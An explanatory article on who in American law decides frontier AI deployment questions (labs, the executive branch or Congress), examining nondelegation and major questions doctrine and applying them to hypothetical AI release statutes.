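# Which Frontier AI Deployment Decisions Belong to Legislatures Rather Than Labs or Agencies

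## What decisions does deploying a frontier model involve, and who makes them now?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the abilities of the most advanced models of its time. Because the definition is relative, a model can lose this status when better ones arrive. The companies that develop frontier models are called labs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead among American labs, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Other labs include Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot.

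American law has not settled who should have authority over these models. Congress has passed no statute that assigns the main decisions, and labs make most of them. Since the spring of 2026, the White House and several agencies, whose powers come from statutes, have become more involved, mostly through requests and voluntary agreements. By the labs' own account, the sums and the dangers are both large. Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that Anthropic, in a leaked prospectus for its stock market listing, laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

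### Models, weights and access

A lab trains a model by feeding huge amounts of text, images and other data through a network of simple processing units. Whenever the network makes a mistake, the training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections between the units. These strengths are numbers called weights, and together they make up the trained model. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

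A trained model's weights are computer files that can be copied for almost nothing, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The way a lab gives others access therefore affects how much control it keeps. With a closed-weight model, the lab keeps the files on computers it controls, and users send requests over the internet through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use the model. The lab can refuse a customer, add a filter or shut the model off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the files, and the lab loses all of those controls because each copy runs on someone else's machine.

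Deploying a model means putting it to use, either internally, for the lab's own staff, or externally, for private customers or for everyone. A model may go through several of these stages, with a separate decision at each.

### Nine decisions

These come in roughly the order in which a lab meets them, though the later ones can arise at any time.

1. Whether to train a more capable model. The lab decides, and in practice money and chips are its main limits. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026 (it appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026)), and included a clause under which nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license to develop one.

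2. Whether to use the model inside the lab, for example to write code or do AI research. The lab decides this alone, and it can do so before anyone outside has heard of the model. Outsiders are badly placed even to object. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists internal deployment among the areas where the public and policymakers know least.

3. Whether to give it to chosen partners only. The lab decides, and since June 2026 it can bring the government into the choice. Anthropic at first limited Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, to a small group that included big technology companies and banks, and then added another 150 organizations, as Fortune (2026) reported. Partners may also get a looser version of what the public gets. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 used the same underlying model, but Anthropic lifted some of the safeguards on Mythos 5 for trusted users in cyber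 defense, as Digital Watch explained in *Who gets to pull the plug on frontier AI?* (2026). Under Trump's order, a developer may give the government up to 30 days with a model before other partners receive it, and may work with officials to select those partners.

4. Whether to release it to the public. Formally the lab decides. In practice the administration has acquired a say, though how much of one varies from launch to launch. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before release under agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as The Star reported in *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). Officials do not block releases under these agreements. But OpenAI had planned an open launch for its GPT-5.6 model in June 2026, and at the government's request it began with a limited preview. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,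 told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026). The go-ahead for a broad launch came in early July.

5. Whether to publish its weights. The lab decides. The clause against mandatory licenses in Trump's order covers the publication and distribution of models as well as their development. Nobody can take this decision back, because a lab has no way to collect the copies that other people have downloaded.

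6. What level of danger should stop a release. Labs set their own thresholds, in safety policies that they write themselves, and they also decide what crossing a threshold means. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, as Horne reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI had paused the model about a month earlier, after it triggered safety protocols, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, and then released it in September. The government has a threshold of its own. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of hacking ability, which models count as "covered frontier models". That label opens the door to the voluntary program. It does not forbid a release.

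7. When to recall a model, that is, to withdraw it once it is in use. The lab can do this whenever it likes, provided that users reach the model remotely. The government can also bring a recall about, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 with an export-control order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

8. Whether anyone may use it for weapons or surveillance. For government use, the lab and the department that buys the model settle this mostly by contract. General statutes on surveillance and the armed forces still bind the department, whatever software it buys. The bargaining can turn rough. The Defense Department has been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February 2026, and the administration has gone to court to defend its attempt to designate the company a "supply chain risk". The Center for American Progress treats this as a response to Anthropic's attempt to negotiate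 the terms of a contract for classified systems. If so, a lab that wants to set limits on military use may pay for it well beyond the lost sale.

9. Whether AI systems may hold public decision-making power, for instance by ruling on benefit claims with no official who can overrule them. American law puts public power in the hands of human officeholders, but Congress has not said in any general statute how far they may rely on a machine's answer. For now the question falls mostly to the agencies that adopt the systems. Trump unveiled an AI-powered entrance to federal services, America.gov, in September 2026. Helping someone find the right form is a long way from deciding their claim, but there are many steps in between, and an agency could take them one at a time.

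Congress currently makes none of these decisions and has not told anyone else how to make them. The existing arrangements are largely voluntary. In August 2026, the leading labs accepted a framework for government review of their models, but the public could not read it (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). In September, six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House that Trump called "morally binding". The companies have since promised to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

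### Four ways to assign a decision

A legislature delegates when it gives someone else the power to make binding decisions. Legislatures do this constantly because their members lack the time and technical knowledge to settle every case, and because statutes are slow to change. A test of a model's hacking ability that Congress wrote into law in January could be useless by autumn. The drawback is that unelected people make choices that bind everyone else, and voters who dislike the result have a harder time finding someone to hold responsible.

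Under this definition, a lab's control over its own model is not a delegated power, because no legislature granted it. An executive order is not a delegation from Congress either. In Order 14409, Trump invoked the authority of "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" without naming any statute on AI models.

If Congress took up one item from the list, the question of how much hacking ability should keep a model off the market, it would have four options.

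A legislature could itself decide what the country will not tolerate. For example, a statute might forbid anyone to release a model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. Officials would still have to run the tests and argue about edge cases, but legislators would have set the limit, and voters could hold them accountable for it.

A legislature could set a standard and have an agency apply it. The statute might bar the release of any model that creates an unreasonable risk of serious attacks on hospitals, banks or the power grid, and list the factors the agency must weigh. The agency would choose the tests and the pass mark. A lab that thought the pass mark was unrelated to such attacks could go to court, where the judge could compare it with the statute.

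Congress could also give an agency open discretion by telling it only to regulate the release of frontier models in the public interest. The agency would then decide which dangers count, how much danger is too much and whether economic benefits can make up for it. A judge would have very little to check those decisions against. A standard that uses a word like "unreasonable" also leaves the agency some discretion, so there is no sharp line between a standard and open discretion, and much of the constitutional law of delegation consists of attempts to draw one.

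If Congress says nothing, the lab decides, as happened with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI defined the "Critical" level, found that the model had reached it, and judged that a release was acceptable anyway. No statute required anyone outside the company to agree. OpenAI's judgment may well have been right, since Astra was harder to trick into misbehaving than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Horne, and a lab knows its own model better than anyone.

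### Why silence allocates power

American law generally lets a company sell a product unless some rule forbids it, so where Congress has passed nothing, whoever controls a finished model's weights decides whether to release it. Public law also supports that control, since courts enforce the lab's contracts and prosecutors can charge anyone who breaks in and steals the files. The lab's freedom to decide is therefore a legal position that Congress could change at any time.

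The lab does not always keep this power, either. When no statute specifies who may hold up a launch, officials can simply ask, and OpenAI complied when they did so with GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI complied because it had seen the Commerce Department act against Anthropic two weeks earlier, but it infers this motive from the timing. OpenAI confirmed the request and said it did not want such vetting to become the norm, which is consistent with either fear or ordinary prudence. In either case, the executive branch gained influence over a release without a vote of Congress. The absence of a statute can therefore favor the president as well as the labs, and it is hard to predict which will benefit more.

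It is reasonable to argue that legislative silence is often the right policy, since nearly everything on sale in the United States got there without a legislator voting on it, and Congress can step in later if things go badly. This argument is fair for a model that people reach remotely, because a later law could still order the lab to restrict it or shut it down. It is much weaker for published weights, because copies would have spread before the law arrived. Stepping in later is also harder than it sounds, since a new statute normally needs a majority in both houses and the president's signature. Inaction requires no vote, so whoever benefits from the present arrangement starts with an advantage.

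California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, the law firm Pillsbury notes, and a bipartisan draft that circulated in Congress in June 2026 would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws. At present, states can decide questions that Congress leaves open. If Congress voted to block states from deciding a question that its own framework did not cover, that vote would return the decision to the labs.

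## What may Congress not hand over to anyone else?

If Congress took up the release of frontier models, its members would probably struggle to agree on how much danger is too much, and they would be tempted to leave that question to an agency. The nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional rule that Congress may not give away its power to make law, limits how far they may go. The rule comes from Article I, which places the federal government's "legislative Powers" in Congress but does not say that Congress must keep them. Judges inferred that requirement, with some help from John Locke, who argued that a legislature holds its power from the people and so has no right to transfer it.

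The rule also has a practical purpose. A statute has to get through both houses and past the president, whereas a single official can sign a regulation. Justice Neil Gorsuch (2019) added in *Gundy v. United States* that legislators can send a problem to the executive, take credit for addressing it, and then blame the executive for whatever it does.

Every justice on the Supreme Court accepts that Congress may leave some decisions to others. In 1825 Chief Justice John Marshall separated "important subjects", which the legislature must regulate entirely, from lesser ones, where it may make a general provision and let others "fill up the details". He did not explain how to tell them apart, and judges have argued about it ever since.

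### The intelligible principle

The modern test comes from a tariff dispute. In the 1920s, a company imported barium dioxide, a chemical, through New York. The Tariff Act of 1922 set the duty at four cents a pound, but customs charged six because President Coolidge had raised it. The act told the president to adjust a duty whenever it failed to equalize the costs of production in the United States and in the main competing country, which here was Germany. The Tariff Commission had to investigate first, and the change could not exceed 50 percent, the amount by which Coolidge raised this duty.

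In *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Company v. United States* (1928), the company argued that the president had made tax law. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument. Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote that Congress does not delegate legislative power if it lays down an "intelligible principle" that the official must follow. He reasoned largely from necessity. Congress could never set every railway rate itself, so it had required rates to be just and reasonable and left a commission to set them.

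The tariff law constrained the president much more than Taft's phrase required. It gave him a calculation to make and capped the result. Later judges applied the phrase to much looser laws.

The Supreme Court has found an intelligible principle missing only twice, both times in 1935, according to the Harvard Law Review's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Both cases concerned a New Deal law, the National Industrial Recovery Act. In *Panama Refining*, one provision let the president ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas but gave no criterion for whether or when he should. In *Schechter Poultry*, another let him approve "codes of fair competition" for industries across the country, guided by little more than the general aim of reviving the economy. Justice Benjamin Cardozo called this scheme "delegation running riot". New York poultry butchers had written the code at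 issue, which often made it a crime to let a customer choose a particular chicken. A separate doctrine limits delegation to private bodies.

The oil provision gave a fairly narrow power with no guidance, and the codes provision gave power over the whole economy with hardly any guidance. A law on frontier models would fall between them, because it would cover a handful of companies whose products may affect everyone else's business.

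### How much is too much?

After 1935 the Court repeatedly approved broad standards. It let agencies license broadcasters in the "public interest", set wartime prices that were "generally fair and equitable" and recover "excess profits" from military contractors. The later case most useful for AI concerns air pollution, because there too an agency had to decide how much risk people should live with.

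The Clean Air Act told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits at the level "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. The challengers pointed out that ozone and particulate matter cause some harm at any concentration above zero, so the EPA could not choose a limit from health data alone. A lower court agreed that this was a problem because the EPA had no rule for deciding how much pollution was too much. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001).

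Justice Antonin Scalia accepted that Congress must give an agency more guidance when it grants more power. Congress need not tell the EPA anything about how to define "country elevators", a type of grain store exempt from some rules, but it must give "substantial guidance" on air standards that affect the entire national economy. Even then, he wrote, the Court had never required Congress to specify how much harm is too much. He found enough guidance in the statute's word "requisite", which meant sufficient and no more than necessary.

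The lower court had sent the standards back so that the EPA could adopt a narrower reading of its own powers. Scalia also rejected this remedy, because an agency that chooses its own limits is exercising the very power that Congress was not allowed to give it. For AI, this means that an agency could not rescue a statute that sets no limits by publishing a testing framework, however good.

### Gorsuch's narrower rule

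In 2006 Congress wrote detailed registration rules for people convicted of sex offenses from then on. It could not agree how to treat roughly 500,000 people with earlier convictions, so it authorized the attorney general to "specify the applicability" of the rules to them. Successive attorneys general made different choices. Herman Gundy, who had pleaded guilty before the new law applied to him, faced another ten years in prison for failing to register.

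Gundy lost by five votes to three in *Gundy v. United States* (2019), with Justice Brett Kavanaugh not taking part. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for four justices, read the provision in context as requiring the attorney general to register the earlier offenders, which left him little to decide. Justice Samuel Alito cast the fifth vote without joining her opinion. *Reason* reported that he would support rethinking the doctrine generally but thought it "freakish" to single out this one law.

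In dissent, Gorsuch proposed letting Congress delegate in three situations. Congress may settle the policy and leave the details to others, as when it let the revenue commissioner design tax stamps for margarine. It may write a rule that takes effect when an official finds a certain fact, as when it authorized the Brooklyn Bridge on condition that the Secretary of War found it would not interfere with navigation on the East River. And it may give another branch wide discretion over matters the Constitution already assigns to that branch, such as much of foreign affairs, which the Constitution assigns to the president.

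He thought Congress could easily have written the registration law to fit. It could have required everyone with an earlier conviction to register, and let the attorney general exempt those who posed no imminent hazard to public safety, using criteria listed in the act. The attorney general would still have had a lot of work, but Congress would have made the basic choice.

Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas joined the dissent. Later in 2019, Kavanaugh wrote in a statement on another Supreme Court case that Gorsuch's analysis "may warrant further consideration". With Alito, that made five possible votes for a stricter rule.

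### The revival that did not come

The test came in June 2025, in a dispute over a charge on phone bills. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress told the FCC to collect what is "sufficient", without setting a rate or a cap. The required payments had risen from under 4 percent of companies' revenue from interstate and international calls in 1998 to nearly 37 percent, partly because that revenue had shrunk.

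In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three, with Roberts and Kavanaugh in the majority. Kagan, writing for the Court, asked whether Congress had made clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power, and found that it had. She reasoned that "sufficient" sets a maximum as well as a minimum, because someone told to order enough food for five people has not followed instructions if 500 boxes of pizza arrive. The statute also specified that the money had to be sufficient for services that are essential, affordable and already used by most households.

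Congress had described these services as "evolving," and the challengers said this let the FCC redefine its own job. Kagan answered that the services could change with technology while the criteria stayed the same. That precedent would help an AI statute, because its technical tests would have to change often.

The sharpest disagreement was over the numerical limit that the challengers wanted. Kagan objected that a $5 trillion cap would satisfy them without constraining anyone. Gorsuch, dissenting with Thomas and Alito, replied that even a silly cap would be useful, because every member of Congress would have to explain it to voters. Kagan was asking whether the law restrains the agency, while Gorsuch was asking whether voters can tell who is responsible, and a statute can do well on one and badly on the other.

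Kavanaugh joined Kagan's opinion in full and also wrote separately. He suggested that the intelligible principle test may have lasted because nobody can agree on a workable replacement. Other rules, including the major questions doctrine, had eased his worries about broad delegations. Under that doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to make rules of great economic and political significance. He would apply the nondelegation doctrine less strictly in national security and foreign policy, and perhaps more strictly to independent agencies, whose heads the president cannot dismiss at will.

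The decision did not reject Gorsuch's 2019 proposal. The challengers had told the justices that they did not need to rule on it, and Gorsuch's 2025 dissent applied the existing test. But two of the five justices who once seemed willing to adopt a stricter rule voted against the challengers, even though they could easily have tightened the existing test.

### Two invented statutes

Suppose Congress passes an Unacceptable Risk Act whose only operative sentence lets an agency block the deployment of any frontier model it judges to pose an unacceptable risk.

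A rival bill, the Named Hazards Act, lets the agency block a public release only if the model can break into the well-defended network of a hospital, bank or power company without human help, or can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen capable of causing an epidemic. The agency must prove this with tests that a second team has repeated. It has 60 days, after which the lab may go ahead. The lab can appeal to a federal court, which must rule within 30 days.

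The Named Hazards Act easily satisfies the present rule because Congress has stated the policy and the boundaries, and a judge can check whether the agency kept to them. The deadline and the appeal add little to the constitutional case because they do not tell the agency what to decide. They matter a great deal to a lab waiting to release a product, though the appeal's usefulness depends on the standard against which the agency's decision is judged.

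The Unacceptable Risk Act is a harder case. Under *Whitman*, Congress need not specify how much risk is too much. But the Clean Air Act specified what the EPA was protecting and required it to work from published scientific criteria. This act does not specify whether the risk is to life, jobs, elections or national pride, or whether a model's benefits count in its favor. Courts have upheld phrases like "public interest" because the rest of the statute gave them content. In his 2025 dissent, Gorsuch warned that a phrase with a settled meaning in one field may have none in another, and "unacceptable risk" has no long legal history with AI models. If the sentence really stood alone, a court could well strike it down, as the Supreme Court did with the provision in *Panama Refining*.

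The act would probably survive if Congress added a paragraph declaring that the act's purpose is to protect the public from cyberattacks and epidemics. Judges prefer readings that uphold a statute, and the declaration would support one. In *Gundy*, Kagan's plurality relied partly on such a declaration, though Gorsuch was scornful in dissent ("Hopes and dreams are not laws").

It would fail under Gorsuch's rule, with or without the paragraph. Deciding which dangers to tolerate is the main policy choice, not a detail, and "unacceptable" is not a fact that an official can find. The government's best argument would be that hacking and biological weapons are matters of national security, where the president has his own powers. That might work for keeping a model from a foreign army, but it is much weaker for a ban on an American company selling software to Americans.

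The Named Hazards Act should also satisfy Gorsuch's rule. Whether a model can break into a certain kind of network is a factual question, though a difficult one. The agency would still have to define "well-defended" and "untrained". Those definitions look more like details than policy, since Congress has already chosen the harm, though a determined lawyer would argue the opposite.

In 1991 the Court upheld a law that let the attorney general temporarily ban a drug when this was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". He had to consider the drug's history of abuse, the extent of that abuse and the risk to public health. Gorsuch cited the decision with cautious approval, because the law seemed to assign mostly fact-finding. An AI statute with a similar trigger and list of factors might satisfy Gorsuch without naming each hazard.

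That flexibility would be worth having because, under the Named Hazards Act, an agency could not stop the release of a model that was dangerous in a way Congress had not listed. It could only ask for a new law.

### Does the doctrine have a basis in history?

Gorsuch's historical case relies on Locke, Madison and Marshall, and on how hard the Constitution makes it to pass a law. It is hard to reconcile with what early Congresses did. Kavanaugh's concurrence lists examples, starting in 1789 with military pensions paid under whatever regulations the president might direct. In 1790 Congress let three officials grant patents for inventions they deemed "sufficiently useful and important". In 1794 it let the president impose embargoes "whenever, in his opinion, the public safety shall so require", a grant of power not far from the one in the Unacceptable Risk Act.

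Gorsuch replied that these laws dealt with matters outside the core of legislative power. He argued that pensions, patents and post roads did not involve making rules for private conduct. Embargoes belonged to foreign affairs, and the president could impose them only while Congress was in recess. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group that filed a brief in the 2025 case, has a good answer. It calls such distinctions "modern inventions" and argues that nobody in the founding era used them to justify the early delegations.

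Gorsuch's reply does not mention an especially awkward item on Kavanaugh's list, a 1790 law that let officials license "any proper person" to trade with Indian tribes under rules the president would prescribe. This was a licensing system for private business with almost no standard in it. Gorsuch could plausibly say that dealings with the tribes were a form of foreign affairs, but if every early example falls under an exception, the examples cannot show that the founders observed the rule.

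The history supports the modest claim that Congress may not hand over its whole job, which no justice in the 2025 case disputed. It gives much less support to Gorsuch's three categories.

### Can judges apply a stricter rule?

Justice Scalia, though wary of big government, doubted that courts could limit how much policymaking Congress delegates. He wrote in a 1989 dissent that once everyone accepts that officials must make some policy judgments, the argument is only about degree, and judges have almost never felt qualified to second-guess Congress on that.

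Gorsuch's best response is that judges often draw difficult lines. They strike down criminal laws for being too vague, and they ruled on the line-item veto even though the separation of powers is a delicate subject. He conceded that it can be hard to say what counts as a detail, and his own examples show the difficulty. They include the margarine stamps, but also a law that let the Secretary of Agriculture make rules for the use and occupancy of public forests. If that law left only details to the Secretary, a good lawyer could probably describe most regulation as details.

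For the same reason, nobody can be sure how much a stricter rule would change. Walters (2022) noted that almost everyone expects large effects, whether they fear or welcome them, but called these expectations speculative.

The existing approach also gives judges more power than it seems to. When they save a vague statute by reading it narrowly, they choose the limits that Congress left out. Gorsuch accused the majority in 2025 of rewriting the phone subsidy law in this way. Keane (2026), in *Nondelegation After Loper Bright*, argues that courts should instead read statutes literally and apply a stronger nondelegation rule to them. A court that did so would probably strike down the Unacceptable Risk Act, and Congress would have to try again. At present, a court might save the Act by deciding that "unacceptable" means a serious risk of mass casualties, which could be a sensible limit but would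 not have been chosen by any elected official.

### What Congress still has to decide

Current doctrine requires Congress to choose a subject, state a purpose and set some outer boundary that a court can recognize. Congress need not list each hazard, set the threshold or choose the tests. A statute modeled on the Clean Air Act could require an agency to regulate the training, internal use, release and recall of frontier models, and the publication of their weights, as "requisite to protect the public safety", on the basis of published evidence. That one sentence would cover five of the nine deployment decisions, and courts would probably uphold it under *Whitman*.

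The doctrine also applies only when Congress grants a power, so it does not cover the government's informal request over GPT-5.6 or a lab's choice of its own danger threshold. If Congress passes a vague law on frontier models, it runs at least a small risk of losing in court, which it can avoid by passing no law at all.

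## When must an agency show that Congress clearly gave it the power?

An administration that wants to control frontier models without a new law can search existing statutes for a general phrase that might cover AI. The major questions doctrine limits this practice by requiring an agency that claims power over a matter of vast economic or political significance to show that Congress clearly granted that power.

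The nondelegation doctrine limits the power Congress may give an agency. Under the major questions doctrine, a court decides whether Congress actually gave the agency the power it claims. If the court finds that Congress did not, it strikes down the agency's action but leaves the statute in place, and Congress can then grant the power in clearer words.

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs, and the justices argued at length about the doctrine. In their opinions, they also review most of the earlier cases.

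### Cigarettes, coal and student loans

In the 1990s, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to regulate cigarettes. Its statute covered drugs, which it defined to include any non-food product "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". Nicotine seems to fit that definition, but the FDA had repeatedly said it had no authority over tobacco, and Congress had passed separate tobacco laws on that understanding. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled against the agency because it doubted that Congress would have given the FDA power over such a large industry in so "cryptic" a way.

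The Clean Air Act required the EPA to base its limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". The EPA had usually interpreted this as measures a plant could take to run more cleanly, but in 2015 it set limits that assumed a national shift from coal to gas, wind and solar power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that Congress had not clearly authorized this. The Court's opinion was its first majority opinion to use the name "major questions doctrine".

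A year later, the Court decided *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023). A statute let the secretary of education "waive or modify" the rules of student aid programs during a national emergency, and the Biden administration cited the pandemic when it tried to cancel about $430 billion of student debt. The Court again ruled against the government, six to three.

In all three cases the agency had a plausible reading of its statute. As Justice Kavanaugh pointed out in *Learning Resources*, the doctrine matters only when the agency's reading is plausible, because an agency whose statute does not cover its action will lose anyway.

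### The signs of a major question

Cost is the most obvious sign that an agency must show Congress clearly gave it the power, though the Court has never set a minimum. The student loan plan involved $430 billion, and a pandemic ban on evictions involved nearly $50 billion. In the coal case, the Court mentioned only "billions of dollars in compliance costs".

The justices also expect Congress to keep the most politically contested choices for itself, and they become more suspicious when an agency does something that Congress has considered and repeatedly declined to authorize.

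Courts are also suspicious when an agency claims a new power under an old law. In 2021 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) ordered large employers to have their workers vaccinated against COVID-19 or tested, a rule that covered 84 million people. OSHA had never adopted a broad public health measure of that kind in its half century of existence, and the Supreme Court blocked the rule.

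Vague statutory text weakens an agency's claim to a power, especially if the text is in a minor provision. Justice Scalia once wrote that Congress does not change the fundamental details of a regulatory scheme through vague terms or minor provisions.

The last sign is distance from the agency's usual work. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention issued the ban on evictions, and the Court thought that regulating the rental market was outside a public health agency's role. By contrast, in *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Court let the federal health department require vaccination for millions of health care workers. The statute did not mention vaccines there either, but the department already set safety rules for hospitals, and hospital staff were used to vaccination requirements.

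Kavanaugh uses cost and political importance to decide whether the major questions doctrine applies. He then uses the age of the law, its wording, and the agency's record and expertise to judge whether Congress was clear enough. Other opinions do not separate the two sets of factors. Nobody claims that a fixed number of factors decides a case.

### Tariffs without the word "tariff"

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president respond to an "unusual and extraordinary" foreign threat once he has declared a national emergency. Among other things, he may "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and the trade deficit, and cited those two words to impose tariffs on goods from almost every country. He was the first president to use the act for tariffs. Within days he raised one of the rates on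 Chinese goods from 34 to 84 and then to 125 percent.

On February 20, 2026, the Court held 6–3 that the act does not authorize tariffs. The six agreed about the act's text, but only three of them relied on the major questions doctrine.

| Justices | Does IEEPA authorize tariffs? | Role of the major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | It applies, and the president lacks clear authorization |
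| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | Unnecessary, because ordinary reading gives the same answer |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | Congress was clear enough, and the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs anyway |

In the majority's analysis of the text, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that "regulate" is a broad word, but that the government could not find any federal statute in which it includes the power to tax. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate securities trading, but everyone accepts that it may not tax that trading. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the act unconstitutional.

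Kagan added that the act pairs nine verbs, such as "block" and "prohibit", with eleven kinds of transaction, for 99 possible actions, and that none of the 98 not in dispute raises revenue.

Kavanaugh thought it absurd that the president could stop all imports from China in an emergency but could not charge even a dollar on them. Roberts answered that taxing is a different kind of power from banning, so the power to ban imports does not include the power to impose even a small tax on them.

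In the part of his opinion that only Gorsuch and Barrett joined, Roberts listed signs that the government needed clear authorization from Congress. The government itself had claimed that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion and support international deals worth $15 trillion. In the past, Congress had delegated tariff powers expressly and with limits, such as a 15 percent ceiling or a 150-day deadline.

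This part does not bind lower courts. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) notes that only the sections with majority support are the opinion of the Court, though the rest may show how the justices would approach a later case.

### Emergencies and foreign affairs

An administration that acted quickly against a dangerous model would probably call the situation an emergency and point to foreign adversaries. The government tried both arguments in the tariff case.

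It argued that Congress writes emergency laws broadly on purpose, since nobody can predict the next crisis. Roberts replied that the Court had already rejected this argument in the student loan case, and wrote that "there is no major questions exception to the major questions doctrine." He also quoted Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Dozens of emergencies under IEEPA are still in force, including one that dates from the Iranian hostage crisis.

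Kavanaugh had a reasonable answer. Congress passed IEEPA in the years after Watergate, when it was cutting back presidential power in many other statutes, but it kept these broad words. It also added safeguards, including reports to Congress and a default one-year limit on each emergency. That looks like a deliberate grant, but a president can renew an emergency, and Congress can end one over his objection only if two-thirds of each house votes to override his veto.

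The disagreement over foreign affairs matters more for AI. Kavanaugh argued that the doctrine does not apply there, because Congress normally wants the president to have discretion in foreign affairs. He cited *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), in which the Court let the government detain an American who had fought with the Taliban, although the law authorizing force after the September 11 attacks did not mention detention.

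Roberts replied that the president has some powers of his own in foreign affairs, but the power to impose tariffs in peacetime belongs to Congress alone. He left open how the doctrine applies to other powers that affect foreign relations. Gorsuch went further and said that the doctrine should weaken only where the president has his own constitutional authority over the subject. Otherwise, he argued, almost any subject could qualify for the exception, since climate change and pandemics also cross borders and the Court had applied the doctrine to both.

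The law firm Arnold & Porter concluded in *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) that foreign affairs is "not a safe harbor" and that companies can now use the major questions doctrine against export restrictions. But Kavanaugh wrote in a footnote that six justices would not apply the doctrine in foreign affairs, counting the three dissenters and the three who do not recognize the doctrine at all. He called the question at least open, which seems right. A lab challenging something like the export-control order of June 2026 would be unwise to rely on the doctrine alone. It would also need to show that the statute's ordinary meaning supported its position, as the companies did in the tariff case.

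### A demand for clear words, or a way of reading them?

Gorsuch and Barrett both joined all of Roberts's opinion and then wrote separately to disagree about what the doctrine is.

Gorsuch sees the requirement of clear authorization as a rule that protects Congress. He argues that executive officials have a strong incentive to exploit loose wording, so judges should insist on clear words when those officials claim an extraordinary power. An interpretation that is merely the better of two may not be enough. He traces the idea to old English cases about people and bodies acting on delegated authority. In one 1786 case, a company of cutlers had power from Parliament to regulate its trade and used it to seize some badly made forks. The judges held the seizure unlawful because Parliament had not expressly given the company a power to confiscate goods.

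Barrett regards the doctrine as part of reading a text in context. In the student loan case, she imagined a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the children have fun. The babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days and a night in a hotel. Most people would say the babysitter went beyond her instructions, even though the children had fun. If the parent had left tickets to the park on the counter, that context would make the trip look authorized even though nobody had mentioned it.

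In the same way, Barrett says, a reasonable reader knows that the Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress and expects Congress to make the biggest choices itself. But she would follow the most natural reading once she had found it, asking "who are we to get in the way?" if the Constitution allows Congress to hand over a power.

Gorsuch replied that the babysitter example works only because people already believe that someone with borrowed authority needs clear permission for anything unusual. If one parent had left the children with the other, the same trip would be fine. His point is good but doesn't settle the argument, because Barrett would count that shared belief as part of the context.

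The choice between Barrett's approach and Gorsuch's could decide a case about AI. Suppose a statute's most natural reading covers frontier models, although Congress never mentioned them and a narrower reading is possible. Barrett's approach should favor the agency, while Gorsuch's should favor the lab. Kagan's approach is close to Barrett's in principle, since she also reads text in context and with what she calls a "modicum of common sense". But the two often disagree about what Congress would sensibly have done, as they did when Barrett voted against the student loan plan and Kagan voted to uphold it.

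### Who fills the gaps in an AI statute?

The major questions doctrine covers only an agency's largest claims of power. A statute on frontier models would leave hundreds of smaller questions open, and the rule courts use for those questions changed in 2024.

For forty years, under the *Chevron* decision, courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* and its companion case, *Relentless, Inc. v. Department of Commerce*, in which fishing companies objected to paying for federal monitors on their boats. According to the summary of the holding on SCOTUSblog's *Relentless* page, courts must now use their own judgment about what a statute means and may not defer to an agency just because the wording is ambiguous.

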